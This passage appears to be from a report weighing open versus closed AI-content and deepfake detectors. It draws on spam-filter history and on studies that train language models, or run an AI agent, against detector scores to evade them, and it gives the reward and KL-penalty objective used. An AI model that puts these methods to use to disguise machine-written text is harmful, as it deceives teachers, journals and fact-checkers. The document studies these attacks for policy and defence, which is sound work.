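Some people who adjust to a detector are honest. A student who wrote her own essay may still rewrite parts of it for fear of a false accusation. If the detector is public, she can check whether she needs to. Otherwise she has to guess, and her changes might make the essay more likely to be flagged. Guessing hurt one simulated borrower in the Prosper study, who would have been approved on her real details. All but one of her contacts had been refused loans, which misled her into changing her details, and the bank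 then refused her.

Ghalme and colleagues' measure, the price of opacity, also counts every error equally. Suppose secrecy helps a university catch ten more cheats but leads it to flag three more honest students. By this measure, secrecy has prevented a net seven errors. But if a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed cheat, the lowest penalty ratio in Dalvi and colleagues' spam tests, the three false accusations outweigh the ten catches. The argument for openness is therefore much stronger where many honest people adjust their work and false accusations do serious harm than where nearly everyone who adjusts is an attacker.

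### Who gets to use and test a detector

Some supporters of open detectors care less about security than about who gets to use them. In March 2021 a video appeared in which a detained politician in Myanmar described giving gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the military had just overthrown. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many people suspected a deepfake. Amateur investigators ran the video through an online detector, which labelled it fake with more than 90% confidence. WITNESS (2021), a human-rights organisation that works with video, thinks it was probably not a deepfake. The investigators had no experts to turn to and didn't know when the detector was likely to be wrong.

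Earlier that year, WITNESS and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, had discussed the detection dilemma with journalists, fact-checkers and activists from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. Many participants leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary organisation, but they were wary of intermediaries with ties to governments or business, and worried that vulnerable communities would be left out. They concluded that access should be "controlled AND open", with some tools available to everyone. They also said that tools have little value without training. After the Myanmar case, WITNESS warned that open tools without support are "more dangerous than useful". Its *Recommendations for Action* (2023) still called for detection tools to be accessible to those who need them most.

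Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher, gave a similar reason for opening his team's tools. In the University at Buffalo article *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), he said that everyone from social media users to police often had to go through someone like him to check a file, and couldn't get a quick answer. His team's DeepFake-o-Meter combined several detectors in one open-source platform.

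TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that ran a free deepfake detector during the 2024 elections, open-sourced its technology partly because it was closing. It had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips in less than a year, according to *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). Its founder, Oren Etzioni, told GeekWire that the high cost of running the service contributed to the closure, and that an open release would have the most impact in the circumstances. The organisation's *Open source release* (2025) offered its image, video and audio detectors, its web application and a social media bot under a licence that allows commercial use. But TrueMedia.org kept some control over the trained weights for its deepfake detectors, the part most useful to attackers. Anyone who wanted them had to apply by email, give an affiliation and purpose, and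 agree to ethical guidelines.

Journalists can also use a detector that hasn't been released publicly. *GODDS* (Postiglione, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection service that has checked files for more than 50 journalists. However, the outlets it names include the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, CNN and Agence France-Presse, which aren't the organisations that WITNESS's participants feared would be left out.

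Outside scrutiny doesn't always require publication either. Liang and colleagues needed only 637 results to reveal a serious bias against non-native English writers, far fewer than the training run in *StealthRL* used. A limited number of queries can therefore be enough for an auditor but far too few for some attackers, though others can cheaply buy all the scores they need. Vetting users would separate auditors from attackers better than charging for access. Shared test sets also help auditors. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, presents more than 50,000 items for testing detectors, partly because most existing test sets cover few recent image generators.

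Queries can reveal a fault, but fixing it usually takes the weights or the developer's help. WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the cases WITNESS analysed gave no reliable result, because of problems such as poor-quality media or unrepresentative training data. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) describes one such case, a suspected walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war. The detectors failed on it because radio speech often has different frequencies from their training audio.

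In earlier tests that anlen and Wojciak cite, both open and commercial detectors did badly on deepfakes collected from the real world, but the open ones improved significantly after researchers retrained them on similar material. A newsroom or forensic lab with the weights and enough examples could do the same for local languages and recording conditions, while users of a closed detector have to wait for its developer to retrain it. If the newsroom or lab keeps its retrained copy private, attackers can practise only on the public version and hope that fakes that evade it also evade the private one.

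## How quickly spam filters lost their effect

Email spam provides the longest record of people being paid to beat classifiers. Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007. Anyone could read all the rules of some filters, while companies kept others secret, so the record gives a rough idea of how much difference openness made.

Many filters of the period used naive Bayes, the method in Dalvi and colleagues' game, which adds up a weight for each word w in a message:

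weight(w) = log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

Words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative weights. SpamAssassin, a free open-source filter, also adds up scores, but many of them come from rules that detect a particular trick, such as deliberately misspelling "Viagra". ClickZ's *Understand SpamAssassin for Better Delivery Rates*, a guide for marketers, listed up to 1.386 points for naming Oprah Winfrey with an exclamation mark and up to 1.575 for large type. The usual threshold for spam is 5 points. The Apache SpamAssassin project publishes a list of the filter's tests and their default scores. Marketers checked their drafts against the rules before sending them, and spammers could do the same.

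### A public filter: SpamAssassin

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages. The messages dated from 1998 to 2010 and came from spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. They switched off every rule that consulted a blacklist because they couldn't recover all the old blacklists, so their results cover only detection based on the messages themselves.

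For each message, Guerra and colleagues noted which release had the most rules that matched it. Release 3.2.0, which came out in January 2007, was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but under 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest had its highest share in the year before it came out. They concluded that spammers began dropping their old tactics as soon as a release appeared.

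That may be right, but some of the fall would have happened anyway. Developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so a release fits earlier spam best even if nobody reads the rules. "Best match" also only ranks the releases against one another, so a release that is no longer the best match may still give a message far more than 5 points.

Guerra and colleagues also checked which messages each release would have blocked at the usual threshold, and sorted the messages into four groups:

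| Share of all spam | Which releases caught it |
|---|---|
| 41% | All of them to some degree, from 57% for the 2002 release to 98% for the 2007 one |
| 36% | At most 7% for the three oldest, at least 99% for the two newest |
| 12% | Almost only the 2009 release, which caught practically all of it |
| 11% | None reliably; the 2007 release did best, at 33% |

When the groups are weighted by size, the 2002 release would have caught about 30% of the whole archive and the 2009 release about 87%. The second group is the most surprising because it still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after SpamAssassin became able to catch nearly all of it. Its senders could have downloaded the filter and seen it catch their messages, but evidently many didn't.

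Old techniques never vanished completely. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old bulk-mail software, while others still believed the old tricks worked. Some spam from 2006 seemed to be coming back in 2010. The 2009 release had dropped 253 older rules and matched this spam less well than its predecessor did, so spammers may have noticed the gap. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer also returned to old padding words once the filter stopped treating them as suspicious.

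### Extinction and coexistence

Pu and Webb had described two patterns in a 2006 study of the same archive. In extinction, a technique dwindles to nothing or nearly nothing. In coexistence, spammers go on using it even though filters detect it. The rest of the techniques followed mixed or erratic paths. Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 messages that mail servers in South Africa had received between 2003 and 2007:

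| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Coexistence | 13% | 31% |
| Mixed or erratic | 39% | 18% |

Both studies classed about half of the techniques as extinct, but the agreement may be partly coincidence. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to create their own. Under their criteria, a technique also counted as extinct if it was absent for most of the period, even if it had never been common. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, and only about half of the older version's tests remained in the newer one.

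Guerra and colleagues measured individual techniques before and after SpamAssassin gained a rule against them. Forged Outlook message numbers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%, but illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. Five of the ten techniques they list as persisting concerned how the sending computer introduced itself to the receiving one. Spammers were moving to botnets, networks of infected computers they controlled remotely, and the extra sending power probably outweighed the few points a public filter added to a message's spam score.

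A technique can also disappear for reasons unrelated to filters. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) reports that a single spam system sent about 60% of the world's spam at its peak. When internet providers cut off the company hosting its servers in November 2008, spam volume immediately fell by two thirds. Any quirk of that system's messages would have disappeared from the counts too. A decline can also begin too early for a particular filter to have caused it. Guerra and colleagues credit filters with the decline of words disguised in HTML, the code that formats an email, but the decline began at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's rule came out in 2004. If filters caused the decline, other filters must have started it.

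### The slow decline of one public rule

*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (Mason, 2005) traced one spam-filter rule through mail from January 2004 to May 2005 to find out how long a rule could stay effective once it was public. The rule checked for an unusual format in the line that separates the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of the spam in the SpamAssassin developers' collection and no legitimate mail.

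The rule entered SpamAssassin's public development code on 16 May 2004, where any spammer could have read it, and became part of a full release in mid-September. It worked about equally well throughout the four months before the release. Its effectiveness then declined slowly, but in May 2005, a year after publication, it was still catching a good portion of spam.

Mason guessed that the rule lasted because many spammers used pirated copies of bulk-mail programs and couldn't get updates, so they couldn't change the separator even if they knew it gave them away. He also thought SpamAssassin wasn't an especially big target compared with the "juicy pool of gullible targets" behind the filters of AOL, then a major internet provider. He had picked this rule to show that a very successful one can last, so it is weak evidence of how long an average rule survives.

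*The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's overall effectiveness barely changed over two years in which both the filter and the spam evolved. SpamAssassin's developers were replacing rules about as fast as the old ones became ineffective.

By 2010, at least one major spam operation was testing its messages against SpamAssassin. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues (2011) gained access to 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. Each of Cutwail's control servers ran a copy of SpamAssassin, which automatically scored every message written by a customer renting the botnet. The customer could then revise the message until it passed. Like Open Ophelia's video editor, Cutwail gave people with no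 technical skill a way to evade detection.

Passing SpamAssassin was far from enough to get a message delivered, though. Cutwail's customers could test a message's wording in private as often as they liked, but they couldn't test its delivery that way. Receiving mail servers accepted only about 30% of Cutwail's 1.7 trillion attempts, and the filters behind those servers would have removed more. Over half of the failures came from addresses that didn't exist, and another 17% from blacklists of sending computers. Blacklists caught about 13% of the infected computers within an hour of coming online, 46% within three hours and 75% within six.

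### A closed filter: Hotmail

*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that Microsoft trained its first filter for Hotmail, its free webmail service, on the mail of 20 users and then didn't update it for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time, because few people used filters and spammers had little reason to avoid those words. As filters spread, spammers quickly learned which words to drop and which innocent ones to add, even though Microsoft hadn't published its filter.

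Two of the spammers' tricks hid words from the filter while leaving them readable on the screen. One replaced ordinary letters with numeric codes. Legitimate mail hardly ever does this, so the trick was easy to detect once Microsoft looked for it, and it fell from 5% of spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 to 0% in 2004. The other split words with invisible HTML tags, which spammers could do in many ways, some hard to detect. Its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. The filter was equally secret in both cases, but spammers had more ways to carry out the second trick.

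In the fastest case that Goodman and colleagues report, spammers adapted within a week of Hotmail deploying new filtering techniques that had worked well on a broad range of past mail. The filter's design was secret, but anyone could open a Hotmail account and test messages against it. Some spammers sent test messages to their own accounts repeatedly until they understood how to beat the filter, and some monitored those accounts during a campaign and changed the messages if they stopped arriving.

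Companies that sold filtering to businesses had similar experiences. MessageLabs ran a closed filter for its customers' mail, and one of its staff told a reporter, "It was almost like they knew what we were doing" (Taipei Times, 2006). The same story cites surveys showing that the amount of spam in people's inboxes had at least stabilised.

Spammers used image spam to get past word filters, which couldn't read text inside a picture. Mail services blocked pictures that loaded from the web, so spammers embedded them in the message. When filter makers began looking for copies of known pictures, spammers altered each copy slightly. A Microsoft spam analyst recalled in *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012) that the 2006 outbreak was the first major campaign he had seen that evaded filters well. By 2012, most filters had adapted and the technique had become much less popular.

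A filter loses some accuracy even when nobody is attacking it in particular. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, trained a filter on one person's mail from different months and tested it on the most recent month. AUROC was 0.9998 with training mail from the month before and 0.998 with mail about six months old, which is ten times as much error but still very good. Spam was changing during those months, partly in response to other filters, but no spammer had reason to study this one. The decay within a week at Hotmail therefore looks like the effect of spammers targeting Hotmail.

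### Good word attacks

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how much those test messages helped against two filters that they had trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. In a good word attack, the spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds words typical of legitimate mail. One filter used naive Bayes. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also gives each word a weight but sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

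Spammers without feedback had to guess which words were good. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. Common English words helped, but it took roughly 850 or more to get a typical message through. The best guesses were words common in ordinary English but rare in spam, which spammers could find by comparing public collections of the two.

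With feedback, the spammer could start from a message that the filter only just blocked, add one word at a time, and note which words got it through. A longer search could find the words with the most weight. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam past each filter:

| Feedback | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
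| About 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Spammers needed about 150 words without feedback and about 30 with it. The first figure slightly understates what they needed, because a spammer with no feedback couldn't know which collection of ordinary English to use, and the one that worked best against naive Bayes worked worst against the other filter, at 735 words. Both filters also wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though some of those errors came from volunteers mislabelling their messages. At a 5% rate, the filters were easier to beat.

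Test messages helped most against the more accurate filter, which relied very heavily on some words. A spammer who found those words needed only nine of them. Whether the search was worthwhile depended on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million messages past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

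They then tested retraining. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, gave the filters this set as extra training data with increased weight, and tried the same attack on another 5,000 messages:

| Filter and search | Loss of blocked spam before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, short search | 62.5% | none |
| Naive Bayes, long search | 87.2% | none (1.4% more blocked) |
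| Maximum entropy, short search | 99.8% | none (0.3% more blocked) |
| Maximum entropy, long search | 99.9% | 0.15% |

One round of retraining undid the attack almost completely, without reducing accuracy on unmodified spam. But the simulated spammer kept using the same 1,000 words, and the filter received thousands of correctly labelled examples of the attack. Lowd and Meek called the experiments preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

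### Open code with private weights

Some open-source filters had a protection that Hotmail and SpamAssassin's shared rules lacked. Anyone could read POPFile's code, but each user trained a copy on their own mail, so the word weights differed on every computer. POPFile's author, John Graham-Cumming, said in a January 2003 talk that spammers seemed to have noticed it and similar programs and started to respond (Graham-Cumming (2003)). But spammers had trouble getting around the private weights. The programmer Paul Graham had argued in 2002 that the words that most strongly mark someone's mail as legitimate are things like their friends' names, which a spammer can't guess.

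In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks he made on the spam filter POPFile. In the first, adding random words got 0.04% of spam through. In the second, he put a remote image in each message to detect which ones got through, and after sending 10,000 messages to one user he had a small set of words that worked on that user. Sending that many messages to reach one inbox is impractical, and switching off remote images stopped the attack. This is perhaps the best evidence from spam filtering for publishing a detector's design while each institution trains a private copy, though POPFile's resistance depended on users labelling their own mail every day.

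Even when spam got past a filter, the changes that got it through could make it less useful to its sender. An excerpt from Finn Brunton's history *Spam* in *Scientific American* describes how filters that weighted individual words made spam's conventional language unusable. Some spammers switched to scrambled passages of literature, often without a link, which might reach the inbox but sold very little.

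### Openness and the value of the target

A public SpamAssassin rule kept much of its effect for a year, while spammers adapted to some of Hotmail's secret techniques within a week. This is the opposite of what we would expect if publication were the main reason filters lose their effect. Mason's second guess fits better. Getting past Hotmail's filters gave spammers access to an enormous number of inboxes, so they worked to discover its secret techniques. Most spammers in 2004 didn't find SpamAssassin's rules worth the trouble of evading, even though they could read them.

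This comparison is weak evidence, however. Mason chose his rule because it lasted, and Goodman and colleagues don't say how many of Hotmail's techniques failed within a week or how badly. Mason counted the spam that matched one rule, Guerra and colleagues compared releases with each other, and the Hotmail percentages show how often spammers used a trick, so none of them measures the share of spam that got through. Some features were also harder to change than others. Anyone can change the words in a message, but changing the separator between its parts may take a new version of the mailing program. Nobody has published a filter for some users, kept the same filter secret for others, and compared the results.

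Cutwail also shows that a public filter can become a bigger target over time. Once the botnet's owners had built SpamAssassin into their software, their customers could check messages against it for free. The filter's openness probably mattered more then than it had in 2004, because spammers could test as many messages as they liked in private, whereas tests on Hotmail left messages on Microsoft's servers.

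For AI-content detectors, this suggests that the number of people with a reason to beat a detector may matter more than whether they can download it. A closed detector that thousands of universities use could lose accuracy faster than an open one that a single journal runs on its submissions. The journal's advantage would last only until someone adapted a popular humanizer to evade its detector.

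Recipients can see and report spam that gets past a filter, which gave owners of spam filters an advantage that owners of AI-content detectors mostly lack. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and it could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour. When an AI-written essay gets past a detector, the teacher who reads it usually never finds out that AI wrote it, so nobody can add it to the training data with the right label.

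### How well mail filters work now

Large mail services say their filters have stayed useful for more than two decades. In *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts (messages that try to steal passwords or money) and malware, and stops nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. That is about 14 billion a day, so a 0.1% failure rate would let through around 14 million. Google repeated the 99.9% figure for phishing and malware in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025).

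These are the company's own numbers, and it doesn't explain how it counts spam that nobody reports. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) reports that a language model the company had trained on phishing, malware and spam was blocking 20% more spam than before. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 20% more of the same spam, so the figure must refer to a narrower category or include growth in the volume of spam. The same post reports that users complained of 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Complaints are better evidence of what people received, though people are also less likely to report a convincing scam.

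None of these figures separates AI-written spam from the rest, so they can't show whether it gets through more often. A Google representative told the Associated Press (2026) that bad advertisements could take the same forms as ever, with people now "able to produce them faster and at higher volume". This probably applies to email as well. AI also removes a disadvantage that word filters used to impose on spammers. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of good words into plausible sentences. The usual result then was gibberish, but a spammer can now get a fluent, innocent-looking message for almost nothing.

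That makes wording weaker evidence than it was, but a mail filter can also check the reputation of the sending computer, whether the message comes from the domain it names, where its links lead, and how many other people have just received something similar. It can block a message on these grounds without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. A detector that receives only an essay can judge only the wording, which is the part of a message that spammers found easiest to change.

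## How far AI-content detectors fall when attackers train against them

Spammers could send thousands of test messages to learn which words helped spam get past a filter. An attacker with a language model can automate that search. The model writes text, the detector scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights until its text usually scores as human. After that, the model can write evasive text without access to the detector.

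### Turning a score into a training signal

Attackers usually train a model against a detector with reinforcement learning, which developers also use to make chatbots more helpful. The model writes several answers, a reward function rates each one, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The attacker calculates the reward from the detector's score, for example r(y) = 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the detector's probability that text y is AI-made.

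Rewarding evasion alone tends to ruin the text. A detector's scores mean little for writing unlike anything in its training data, so it may score gibberish as human. Attackers therefore usually maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model:

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the texts y that π writes. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and large if the model often writes things that the original would almost never have written. β sets how much weight the divergence gets.

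The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

In other words, training changes how often the model writes each text, starting from how often the original would have written it. Suppose a model writes three kinds of text, and the detector finds gibberish slightly more human than plain prose:

| Kind of text | Original share | Reward | Share with β = 0.2 | Share with β = 0.02 |
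|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, typical of AI | 90% | 0 | 14% | 0% |
| Plain but fluent | 9.99% | 0.8 | 86% | 4% |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | 1 | 0.2% | 96% |

With the stronger penalty, the model mostly switches to plain prose, while with the weaker one, its output fills with gibberish and scores slightly better. The penalty protects fluency because the original model was fluent. It protects meaning less well, since swapping one name or number can change a text's meaning but hardly change its probability.

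### The first systematic test

Nicks and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of this attack in 2024. They used Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, to continue the openings of web pages for about 120 tokens. For each detector, they trained the model at three penalty strengths and kept the version that evaded best without raising perplexity on human web text by more than 1 from its starting value of 8.7. Higher perplexity means the model predicts ordinary English less well, so a large rise is a sign of damage.

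The table gives each detector's AUROC. RoBERTa-large is a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019, and the other four are commercial services.

| Detector | Before training | After training against this detector | After training only against RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Originality | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
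| Winston | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Perplexity rose only from 8.7 to 9.0 in the attack on RoBERTa-large. The same model, retrained without any scores from Originality, cut Originality's AUROC to 0.69, almost as low as a direct attack did. Nicks and colleagues point out that Originality also used a RoBERTa-like model, so the two detectors probably relied on similar features of the text.

Originality was the only commercial detector accurate enough before the attack to lose much accuracy. GPTZero and Winston were already close to guessing, and Sapling was mediocre before and after. The GPTZero result is also unclear, because the paper elsewhere gives an AUROC of 0.16 for what seems to be the same retrained model.

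Some of the starting scores may be weak because Nicks and colleagues ran this test on text from a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. More recent versions of GPTZero also tend to mistake base-model text for human writing. But Originality scored 0.99, so at least one detector of the time could recognise it.

About 10,000 scores, which rank 5,000 pairs of passages, were enough for a meaningful attack on the RoBERTa-large detector. Doubling the length of the passages raised the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on the original model's text, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 after the attack.

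The attack also worked across kinds of writing. Training a chat version of Llama-2 on essay prompts cut RoBERTa-large's AUROC on essays from 0.83 to 0.26. Training it on general instructions instead, with example texts written by ChatGPT, still cut the AUROC on essays to 0.43. An attacker may therefore not need a new training run for every kind of assignment.

Nicks and colleagues had GPT-4 and human raters compare the trained models' writing with the original model's. GPT-4 preferred the text of a model trained against RoBERTa-large with a moderate penalty 52% of the time. Human raters compared 182 pairs of passages, with two raters per pair, and 61% of their judgments favoured the original over a model trained against Originality. Quality fell much further when the penalty was too weak. One model trained against GPTZero cut that detector's AUROC to 0.06, but one of its passages drifted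 from brain-imaging evidence to the unrelated topic of lost British battalions in Singapore.

### What the fall means for a pile of essays

In the most practical of these experiments, Nicks and colleagues trained a small chat model, Zephyr, to write stories that Originality would classify as human-written, then trained the resulting model for a second round. After the first round, which took about two hours, Originality's AUROC had fallen only from 0.94 to 0.85, but the share of AI stories it caught at a 1% FPR had fallen from 89% to 32%. After the second round, its AUROC was 0.71 and it caught 23%.

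Suppose a school receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-made, and runs a detector with these error rates:

| | Before the attack | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 890 | 320 | 230 |
| AI essays missed | 110 | 680 | 770 |
| Human essays flagged | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that a flagged essay is AI-made | 91% | 78% | 72% |

After the attack, the school still makes 90 false accusations but correctly flags far fewer students. It wrongly flags about one student for every two or three it rightly flags, compared with one for every ten before the attack. A pass also becomes much less informative. The share of passing essays that are AI-made rises from about 1% to 8%, close to the 10% the school would expect without a detector.

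These figures hold only if everyone who uses AI uses the evasive model. If just a tenth of them do, the detector still flags 824 AI essays, and 90% of its flags are correct.

### StealthRL and the loss of meaning

An attacker can also train a model to rewrite finished text, so a student can write with any chatbot and disguise the result afterwards. In StealthRL, Ranganath and Ramesh trained such a model by having it produce eight rewrites of each text and scoring them with two detectors and a measure of similarity to the original. They gave similarity a tenth of the weight of evasion. After training, the model rewrote each text once, without using a detector.

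They tested it on about 14,700 AI texts, using roughly 15,300 human texts to set the thresholds:

| Detector | Used in training? | AUROC before | AUROC after | TPR at 1% FPR before | TPR at 1% FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | yes | 0.81 | 0.69 | 20.3% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | yes | 0.66 | 0.09 | 38.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | no | 0.71 | 0.06 | 36.7% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | no | 0.98 | 0.89 | 84.3% | 8.9% |
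| Mean | | 0.79 | 0.43 | 45.0% | 2.4% |

The detectors' catch rate fell to 2.4%, but it was only 45% before the attack. The detectors date from 2019 to 2024. RoBERTa-large was trained on GPT-2 output, and Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars with two small GPT-2 models. Only MAGE, a classifier published in 2024 with the dataset used in the test, performed well before the attack. The attack cut its detection rate by about nine tenths, even though the attacker had never used MAGE's scores.

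The mean AUROC of 0.43 is close to chance, but Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.06, a more extreme version of the reversal that Rivera Soto and colleagues saw in Fast-DetectGPT. Binoculars ranked the rewritten texts as more human than real human writing nearly every time, so reversing its score would give an AUROC of about 0.94. The rewrites were far less predictable than the originals, with a perplexity of 149 under GPT-2 compared with 27.

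Training against different detectors can change a model's writing in different ways. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026), an entry to a competition on evading detectors, training raised the share of texts that passed a surrogate detector from 1.5% to 98.5%. The model learned to avoid what that detector measured, mainly by simplifying its language, and its writing did not become richer or more human.

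Some of StealthRL's success didn't depend on detector feedback. Ordinary paraphrasing by a language model reduced the mean TPR from 45% to 28%. Ranganath and Ramesh also tried the method from *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), which uses a detector's scores to choose among several paraphrases without training a model. Choosing from four candidates lowered the TPR to 22%. StealthRL's training lowered it much further, to 2.4%. But swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets lowered it to 3.4% without any training, although this makes text harder to read and software can undo it by converting the letters back.

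StealthRL's rewrites evaded detectors but preserved less of the original meaning than ordinary paraphrases did. One test used a language model to estimate the probability that the original and the rewrite each implied the other, and took the lower of the two. Ordinary paraphrases averaged 0.97 and StealthRL's rewrites 0.32. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model acting as judge, gave StealthRL 2.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases. The examples can look better than these scores suggest. In one published example, StealthRL rewrote a garbled explanation of how a car works in smoother English, though the explanation was still mechanically wrong. A student who handed in such rewrites without checking them might get past the detector with an essay that no longer made the same argument.

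### Evading while keeping the meaning

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to find out how much evasion remains when the rewrite has to stay close to the original. A fixed weight on similarity, as in StealthRL, doesn't guarantee any particular level of it. They set a minimum instead:

maximise E[evasion] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[similarity] ≥ 0.85

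During training, the algorithm multiplies similarity by a weight λ. It raises λ when average similarity falls below 0.85, so that preserving meaning counts more, and lowers λ when average similarity is above 0.85, so that evasion counts more.

They measured similarity with BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with its closest counterpart in the other, taking context into account. Their main target was the MAGE detector:

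| Rewriting method | Average similarity | AI texts that pass MAGE at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 0.854 | 27.6% |
| StealthRL | 0.613 | 78.9% |
| Training for evasion only | 0.798 | 99.5% |
| Training with the similarity limit | 0.857 | 95.7% |

MAGE's TPR fell from about 92% to 4% on rewrites that stayed as close to the originals as ordinary paraphrases did. This is better evidence against detectors than StealthRL's results, because the detector started out strong and the attack didn't rely on badly degrading the text.

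When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 0.85 to 0.90, however, the average AI probability that MAGE gave the rewrites went from 29% back up to 98%, and evasion nearly vanished. This suggests that the model needs a fair amount of freedom to change the wording to get past the detector. But an average of 0.90 is stricter than ordinary paraphrasing achieves, so many legitimate rewrites would fail it too.

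BERTScore is also an imperfect measure of meaning. Wang and colleagues chose it because it is more sensitive to small changes than another common measure. In their own examples, though, "Alicia gave Marcus the camera before the concert" scores 0.92 against the same sentence with the names swapped, and reversing which age group a vaccine works for gives a score of 0.93. Both changes would pass even the stricter limit. An average of 0.857 therefore shows that the rewrites stayed close in wording, but not how many changed a fact.

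### Attacks on stronger detectors

All the detectors that Wang and colleagues attacked are free to download, and most are several years old. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran StealthRL's released model on 256 AI-written passages and submitted the rewrites to GPTZero and Pangram. The model couldn't evade either detector to a useful degree while preserving the passages' meaning. StealthRL wasn't trained on these detectors' scores, so the result shows only that an attack on old open detectors didn't carry over to two strong commercial ones.

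In *DAMAGE*, Pangram employees Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) attacked their company's detector by training GPT-4o to imitate commercial humanizer outputs that had evaded it. The detector still caught 93.2% of 2,000 essays rewritten this way. The rewritten version beat the original in only 14% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, so the attack also damaged the writing.

That is a far smaller fall than Originality's, but the attack was weaker. The model trained once on a fixed set of successful rewrites, without trying new ones and learning from their scores. The 93.2% was also measured at the detector's default threshold, which wrongly flagged about 3.4% of human essays. Masrour and colleagues give no figure at a 1% FPR. They had a commercial interest in the result, although they published enough detail to show these limits.

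An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, can use a detector's feedback without any training. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) let Claude Opus 5 submit up to 15 versions of each text to Pangram 4 and revise them in response. The average share of text that Pangram classified as AI-generated fell only from 77.4% to 74.8%, and the average quality score fell from 0.87 to 0.82. On health questions, Pangram still gave the agent's answers the maximum AI score.

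This is good evidence that a capable model can't easily evade a strong detector in a few tries. It doesn't show that the detector would withstand training, because the agent started afresh with every text, whereas a training run can combine small clues from tens of thousands of scores. Dhingra and Pruthi also tested this condition on only 30 examples of each kind of task.

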